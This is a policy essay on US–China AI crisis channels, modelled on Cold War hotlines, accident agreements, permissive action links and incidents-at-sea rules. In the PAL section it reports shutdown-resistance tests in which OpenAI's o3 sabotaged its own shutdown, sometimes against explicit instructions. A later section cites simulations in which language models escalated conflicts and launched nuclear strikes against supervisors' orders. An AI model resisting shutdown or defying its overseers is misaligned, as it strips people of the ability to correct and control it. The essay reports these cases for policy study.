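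The timing was most awkward in November. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Under the earlier controls, Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing any chips. The new rule dealt with this remote access.

The meeting went ahead, and Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day. So a measure aimed at the rival's AI industry did not prevent a discussion of shared risks. Keeping chips out of the talks probably helped, much as separating the hotline from disarmament had helped in 1963, and Brookings had advised negotiators to leave the controls aside. But China wants chips more than it wants an alert system, so if negotiators cannot discuss chips, the United States has less to offer in return for a deeper agreement on safety.

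The improved US–China relationship may not last. In Channel NewsAsia's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts list the new chip restrictions among the things that could test it.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have two publicly known crisis lines: a leaders' hotline set up in 1998 and a telephone link between their militaries added in 2008 (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

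These links have often failed when Washington wanted them most. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton for a week. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's Indo-Pacific coordinator, complained that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing refused.

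At least one contact seems to have worked. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the military link to reassure his counterpart, telling him that he would call before any attack and that it would not "be a surprise".

Analysts disagree about why other calls failed. One explanation is that Chinese officers have no authority to discuss a crisis until the party leadership has decided on its position. That would account for an unanswered call or a long delay. It fits the balloon case less well, because China's defence ministry declined that call in protest, saying that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

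China may also see an advantage in leaving the United States unsure. Redden and Saunders made this argument about encounters at sea, where danger might persuade the Americans to patrol less, while a dependable telephone line would make patrols safer. Ruhl, who puts more weight on habit, thinks the Cuban missile crisis taught American and Soviet leaders to use their hotline, and that China and the United States have not built a similar culture. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise urges the two governments to get used to talking.

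The 2020 call suggests that the link works when Beijing is worried and wants information. Calls seem more likely to fail when Washington wants to calm a crisis that Beijing blames on the United States. This is a tentative reading of a few cases. Governments classify most crisis communications, as Ruhl points out, so the public record may leave out quiet successes.

The explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If Beijing ignores calls in order to gain leverage, it has less reason to ignore a warning about a runaway model that could damage Chinese banks or power stations. If officers lack the authority to answer, they will have to wait for the leadership before responding to an AI alert, as with any other call. That delay could be serious in Ruhl's scenario, where an AI system built in a third country is trying to get into critical infrastructure and the two governments have only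 minutes to act.

As a partial response, the two militaries promised in the September agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, separately from the AI channel. Neither government has said which line an officer should use if a military AI system malfunctions.

### The 1971 agreement as a model

Ruhl's proposal draws on the 1963 hotline and on the Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. In the 1971 agreement, each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. It also had to notify the other immediately of certain events that could create a risk of nuclear war:

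- an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation;
- the detection of unidentified objects by its missile warning system;
- signs of interference with that system or its communications.

If a government's weapon was involved in an incident, that government had to try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Each side also notified the other before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction. They would mainly use the hotline for urgent messages.

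Ruhl suggested that an AI version could use a new line or the existing ones, and cover both civilian and military systems. For instance, if an American autonomous craft lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, American officers could tell the Chinese military that its behaviour was unintended. The two governments could also notify each other of major AI training runs or new AI-enabled military systems, instead of missile launches. Ruhl compared this to Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report to the US government. That order has been revoked, so Washington would need another way to learn about training runs before it could tell Beijing about them.

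Ruhl also mentions proposals for an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the rules for incidents at sea. An American government commission made one such proposal, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the naval agreement as a model for managing the US–China rivalry. Ruhl advocates such measures and discloses that the fund he manages paid for a study that developed the idea.

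The 2026 channel combines the functions of two US–Soviet arrangements, the 1963 hotline and the 1971 warning system. The hotline did not need a definition of an emergency, because a leader could decide when to send a message. Officials in a warning system need to know in advance what they must report, which is why the 1971 list matters. The AI channel's vague wording does little harm if the channel is only a line for officials who want to talk, but if it is the alert system Bessent described, it cannot work reliably until the two governments agree on which events should trigger an alert.

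In 1963 the American and Soviet governments also settled the hotline's equipment in detail before they signed the agreement, and the Americans sent the first test message ten weeks later. By 5 December 2026, about ten weeks had passed since the White House announced the AI channel, but that September announcement was more like Moscow's acceptance of the hotline in April 1963, when negotiators still had to settle the details, than like the signing. The hotline was working almost five months after Moscow accepted it. At the same pace, the AI channel would open in February 2027.

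## Whether the conditions hold for AI

The channel that Trump and Xi endorsed in September 2026 requires little of either government, as the hotline did in 1963. Some American proposals go further, such as sharing safety technology with China or agreeing on rules for autonomous weapons. The same six conditions apply to these proposals as to the Cold War measures, and AI meets several only in part.

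### A danger that both sides see

The hotline followed a crisis that frightened both leaders. The nearest equivalent for AI came in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. The same model helped to revive the official talks. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude that a single company can now produce the means for cyberattacks on a scale that no state can match.

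AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, also caused incidents in 2026, including the one at Hugging Face. In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told American AI companies to report incidents and rogue behaviour. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

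These events worried Washington but were not a common shock like the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders faced the same war at the same time. The agent at Hugging Face was American, so Beijing could blame an American company's carelessness. The rise in AI-enabled attacks is even harder to treat as a shared danger, because one government may be behind an attack on the other. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to try to spy on about 30 companies and government bodies. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg point out that China's premier had presented his country as an architect of global AI governance only a few months earlier.

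The two governments could more easily see a danger from third parties as shared. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks the main threat is that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Neither government would gain from that, just as neither Washington nor Moscow would have gained from a stolen warhead in 1991, but the threat from AGI is still a forecast.

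Even opponents of an agreement accept that much of the danger is real. Dodge and Hochberg call it "incredibly important" to find some way of controlling the spread of the most capable systems, but they dispute the idea that China would help.

### Leaving the main military contest untouched

A general limit on AI would affect almost everything the two countries compete over. Dodge and Hochberg note that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein. They regard AI as an industrial contest over chips, factories, electricity and skilled people, which negotiators cannot count and cap the way they can missiles.

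How much either country could safely give up depends on how decisive AI would be in a war. Fearon argues that even a large lead in AGI would not let a state attack a nuclear rival safely. The attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, falling somewhat behind in AI would not be fatal. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might still attack first.

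Sharing safety methods raises a narrower problem, because some of them also make AI more capable. RAND gives three examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can be used to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. A test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train it to attack. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, and these would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

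RAND considers it safer to discuss how to manage risks, which abilities should count as dangerous, how companies should report incidents and how to run a safety institute. A Chinese developer would not learn how to build a stronger model from any of these discussions.

Safety measures could increase risk by making people more willing to use AI. RAND compares this effect to fitting a car with seatbelts and better brakes. If China's armed forces trusted their AI more, they might use it in more places, including some where a failure could start a crisis. People raised the same objection about PALs.

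Holding back safety methods may also achieve little, since Chinese researchers will probably discover most of them anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. Brundage and Werner (2025), who favour cooperation in *America First Meets Safety First*, also concede that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined", but reply that the same was true of nuclear technology. American and Russian weapons scientists still found subjects outside the warhead to work on together. An AI equivalent might be protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft by criminals.

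### Keeping secrets safe

This was the only condition that separated all the Cold War successes from all the failures, and it would be very hard for a limit on AI to meet. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, considered limits on autonomous weapons in 2021. According to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a state could prove that a weapon was not autonomous only by letting foreign inspectors see its code at short notice. The commission thought states were unlikely to agree, because the inspectors would learn too much about the weapon.

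Nuclear inspectors can measure physical properties, such as a warhead's radiation, and check the result against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no comparable way to detect what harm an AI system might do. Interpretability may one day provide one, but its methods do not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive. In the AGI collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets.

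Faster progress makes cheating harder to deter. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state needed a 44 percent chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating when secret arming had a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period. Suppose faster technology raises that 10 percent to 30 percent and the other invented values stay the same. The cheat's expected gain is then 17 (0.3 × 60 − 1), while its expected loss is at most 10, even if the watching state detects every attempt that has not yet succeeded, so no amount of inspection would deter cheating. In this example, inspection can no longer deter cheating once secret arming has about an 18 percent chance of success. That threshold would be higher if the military prize were smaller or the deal more valuable.

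Brundage and Werner think verification would probably have to rely on tracking computing power, and suggest the joint nuclear tests of 1988 as a model. Computing power has the advantage of depending on physical chips and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that this would help, since nobody enforces the existing chip controls strictly enough. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organizations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services.

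These cases show that hardware gets past export controls. They are weaker evidence about a system in which both governments declare their data centres and let the other side monitor them. They are also a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, which is for the United States to deny China chips, software, cloud access and talent without any agreement. That policy relies on tracking the same hardware without Chinese help. Their answer is stricter enforcement, which they think could preserve the American advantage for up to ten years.

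NSCAI suggested research on a way for an AI weapon to keep records that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check if they suspected a violation. Like the filter that the Soviets and Americans used in 1988, the method would show inspectors only what they needed to know.

Rivals might be able to research verification together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judges possible subjects by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It rates verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable. Working on verification would not commit either government to a limit, but without that work they may never have a limit that both can check.

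Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members would agree on watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols, so that an observer could tell the two apart without seeing how either worked. This would reduce the need for inspection, but a government that wanted to hide a military system would have a strong incentive to leave the watermark off. The cartel would therefore have to make membership valuable enough that members would not risk exclusion by cheating.

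None of these difficulties affects an agreement to warn each other about accidents, which would require no inspection.

### An owner with authority and a counterpart

The US and Soviet governments owned the warheads, ships and telegraph terminals that their agreements covered. Private companies build the most advanced AI, so an American official who promises restraint may not be able to deliver it. The clearest recent test of this involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

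*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had made this request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it wanted any further research left to a small team in close contact with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

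On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Its denial is compatible with a narrow request about cryptography. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

If the reports are right, the administration had to ask, and it knew about the research only because the companies had come forward. Eisenhower did not need a contractor's consent to stop nuclear tests in 1958. The task force does not obviously change this. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and oversees the NSA (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). But when Trump announced the task force, he did not say what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)).

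The agencies may have more influence in practice than the law gives them. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, Washington could already enforce some limits on its own companies. But secret enforcement would not reassure Beijing, which could not see it.

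This episode supports the view that security agencies are the only workable channel. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption emergency. If another department ran the talks with China, it would still have to ask the NSA whether a Chinese warning was credible. NSCAI likewise wanted military and security officials to join diplomats in any strategic dialogue with Beijing.

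The argument is convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, but the NSA would be an awkward partner. Chinese officials would wonder what a code-breaking agency was leaving out of its warnings. American intelligence officials feared that China would steal the cryptography research, so they would be reluctant to discuss it with Chinese counterparts. And much of the expertise is in the companies, whose researchers found the weaknesses.

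RAND found in January 2025 that China had no official national body for AI safety, although several institutions did similar work. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so Beijing might learn of a serious failure sooner than Washington would. Regular contact between the two countries is weaker. NTI, an American nuclear security organization, says that strategic competition has derailed official contacts in its field. Experts from the two countries still met in July 2026 at the training centre near Beijing that their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

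### Compensating the sceptics

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the Limited Test Ban Treaty in return for four safeguards. An administration would have to answer some serious arguments to win over today's sceptics.

Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to sign an AI agreement because it "intends to cheat". They say China has a long record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They argue that US courts would enforce an AI treaty, but the Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced it in China. They also argue that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the poor Soviet record on arms control, and add that Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme spread technology and training that sometimes ended up in weapons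 programmes. NSCAI favoured talks, but it also predicted that Russian or Chinese promises to ban autonomous weapons "would be empty ones".

The difference in legal systems is the hardest of these points to answer, because it does not depend on guessing China's intentions. Even a Chinese government that had not planned to cheat would face less resistance at home than an American one would if it later decided to. But the argument applies to limits on what each side may build. If China broke a promise to warn the United States about a runaway model, the United States would be no worse off than if China had never made it, unless it had relaxed its own defences. China would also want to keep the promise in some cases, such as if it needed American help to stop the model.

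Brundage and Werner's strategy could be the basis of a bargain with sceptics, in which the United States cooperates on catastrophic risks while competing hard on everything else. An administration could promise to keep its chip controls, build more data centres and preserve its right to withdraw. But American sceptics already have most of this. The government tightened the chip rules in November 2026 without asking them for anything in return.

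They still want even stricter denial, which would make an agreement less attractive to China. Baruch had the same difficulty in 1946. There is little public evidence of what would satisfy sceptics in the Chinese military.

The companies could also block a measure by refusing to carry it out. Vaynman and Volpe think companies might join a cartel for commercial reasons, since governments could pay more for approved systems, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets and help with the cost of meeting the standards. These incentives resemble the safeguards of 1963, which promised the weapons laboratories continued work.

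### Political cover from national leaders

In April 2025 Brundage and Werner predicted that Trump might be more open to a narrow AI safety deal than his rhetoric suggested. He liked bargains based on shared interests and cared less than earlier presidents about promoting a liberal international order, and that promotion had long caused friction with China. He had also spoken of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which they took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control of it. The September 2026 agreement supports their prediction, though it has produced little so far.

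The administration has also played down AI safety. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. But the administration's public documents are mild about China. Dodge and Hochberg, two of the sceptics, complain that its 2025 AI plan mentions the country only twice and that its 2026 defence strategy raises the possibility of "a decent peace". Such language gives the president more room to negotiate with China.

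This political cover depends so heavily on one man that it is uncertain how long it would last. A discovery that China had stolen the cryptography research could end the AI talks, much as the Cox Report led to the end of the laboratory exchanges. Chinese leaders need political cover too. Brundage and Werner argue that Beijing will take precautions more readily if it does not believe the United States wants to use AI to undermine the party's rule.

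### Does security framing speed up the race?

Some critics think that treating AI as a security matter increases the danger whatever the two governments agree on. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that, during the arms race with the Soviet Union, American nuclear researchers developed the first methods for judging whether a dangerous technology was safe enough. Defence systems still have to meet standards based on that work. The critics say people now use talk of an arms race with China to justify abandoning these methods for AI. Brundage argues in the AGI collection that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that companies are already visibly doing so.

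The nuclear history supports the critics' complaint about how people invoke the race today, but it also shows that rivalry and strict safety analysis can coexist. Brundage's evidence concerns commercial competition, which would exist even if nobody mentioned national security.

The reported request to pause cryptography research is evidence against the critics, because a security agency apparently tried to slow work that the companies would otherwise have continued. But the request involved no cooperation with China, and one motive was to keep the results from Beijing. It also fits securitization theory's prediction about secrecy, since the public learned of it only months after the private discussions began. So security framing can slow dangerous research, but in this case it did so in a way that helped only one side.

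Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption that a faster race is more dangerous. In her paper for the collection, she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the riskiest, because neither side knows what the other can do, and that a quick, open race would shorten it. Brundage would reply that speed itself causes accidents. The collection's editors add that competition may also make governments less open, in which case the race would be fast but not open.

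### Two proposed transfers from the Cold War

NSCAI proposed adapting two of the Cold War measures to AI. One is a "PAL for AI", an idea also associated with commission member Jason Matheny. The other is a version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous weapons. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Condition | PAL for AI | Autonomous incidents agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Partly | Doubtful |
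| Contest untouched | Only for simple locks | Yes |
| Secrets safe | Only for simple locks | Yes, for visible behaviour |
| Owner with counterpart | Partly | Partly |
| Sceptics compensated | No | Unclear |
| Leaders' cover | Unclear | Partly |

### A permissive action link for AI

NSCAI recommended research on standard ways to stop unauthorized people from using an autonomous weapon or changing its settings to alter what it does. The United States could share the results with Russia and China where appropriate. The commission cited the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union as a precedent, although it dated this to the 1970s instead of the early 1960s.

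The simplest version would be a coded switch that keeps a drone from firing until an officer enters the code. The switch would be separate from the drone's AI, so explaining it would reveal nothing about how the AI works. But China's engineers have known about coded switches for decades, so they would probably learn little from the explanation.

A lock on an AI model is also harder to make secure than a PAL on a nuclear weapon, because the model itself may try to get around it. Some models have done so in tests. In May 2025 Palisade Research gave several models tasks during which they learned that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial and the model is now old, but the results suggest that a lock made only of instructions to the AI would not be enough. Unlike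 a warhead, a stolen model can also be copied, so a thief who removes its lock can make as many unlocked copies as they like.

A more useful PAL for AI would make the system itself reliably obey its commanders and refuse everyone else. This would reduce the danger much more, but it would also be a military advantage, because commanders could give a dependable system more important work. NSCAI said in a note that it was not clear whether any technology could reduce unauthorized or accidental escalation without also greatly improving the system's military performance.

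The hardest condition for an AI version of the PAL to meet is therefore that it leave the main military contest unaffected. The methods that would best protect Americans from a Chinese malfunction are also the ones China's armed forces would most want. Secrecy is the next obstacle, because engineers could not explain such a method without discussing how their models work. Ding found that help with complex nuclear locks depended on years of contact between engineers, which American and Chinese experts on military AI have not had.

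### Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft

The second, more modest proposal came from NSCAI, which suggested that the United States, Russia and China work toward an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with rules of the road for autonomous military systems. It cited a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) on ways to build confidence between militaries that use AI.

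The commission worried that AI would speed up warfare and leave less time to calm a crisis. Brookings divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. Rules of the road would help at initiation, by making a drone's movements less likely to look like an attack. A hotline helps mainly with the response. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments that add to the worry about speed, in which researchers had language models play military or political leaders in simulated conflicts. All five models in one study escalated conflicts to some degree, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. In another study, some of the 12 newer models tested launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. The simulations used general-purpose models, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would.

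An agreement on behaviour would avoid two problems that have held up a ban on autonomous weapons: defining them and checking compliance. States have been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Rules for encounters could cover every uncrewed ship and aircraft, regardless of how autonomous each one is. Checking compliance would not require access to the code, because radar and cameras can show whether a drone came too close or simulated an attack.

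The rules would not satisfy people who want a ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, human rights and arms control advocates warn that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. But a measure that leaves both sides' weapons alone is easier for military sceptics to accept.

NSCAI also wanted states to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent the systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations without human intervention. These could be valuable, but inspectors would have to examine a rival's software to confirm that the tripwires were there. Negotiators could accept them as an unverified promise or leave them out of an agreement, much as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

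Complaints about drones would be harder to settle than complaints between the American and Soviet navies were. An admiral can punish a pilot who breaks the rules, but if a drone breaks them, its navy can blame a software fault. The other side will find it hard to tell a real fault from deliberate harassment. The navy can promise to fix the software, but cannot easily prove that it has. One solution would be to hold each navy responsible for whatever its drones do, regardless of the cause. That would fit NSCAI's view that commanders remain accountable for the weapons they use.

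Both countries' armed forces could run the agreement, though Beijing has often ordered its defence ministry to break off contact. The hardest condition to meet is that both sides see the same danger. Unlike the Soviet navy in 1972, China has seemed less worried about accidents than about American surveillance. Uncrewed craft might make accidents seem even less serious, since a collision between two drones kills nobody. China's position could change as it sends more of its own drones far from home, where a malfunction might draw it into a fight it had not chosen.
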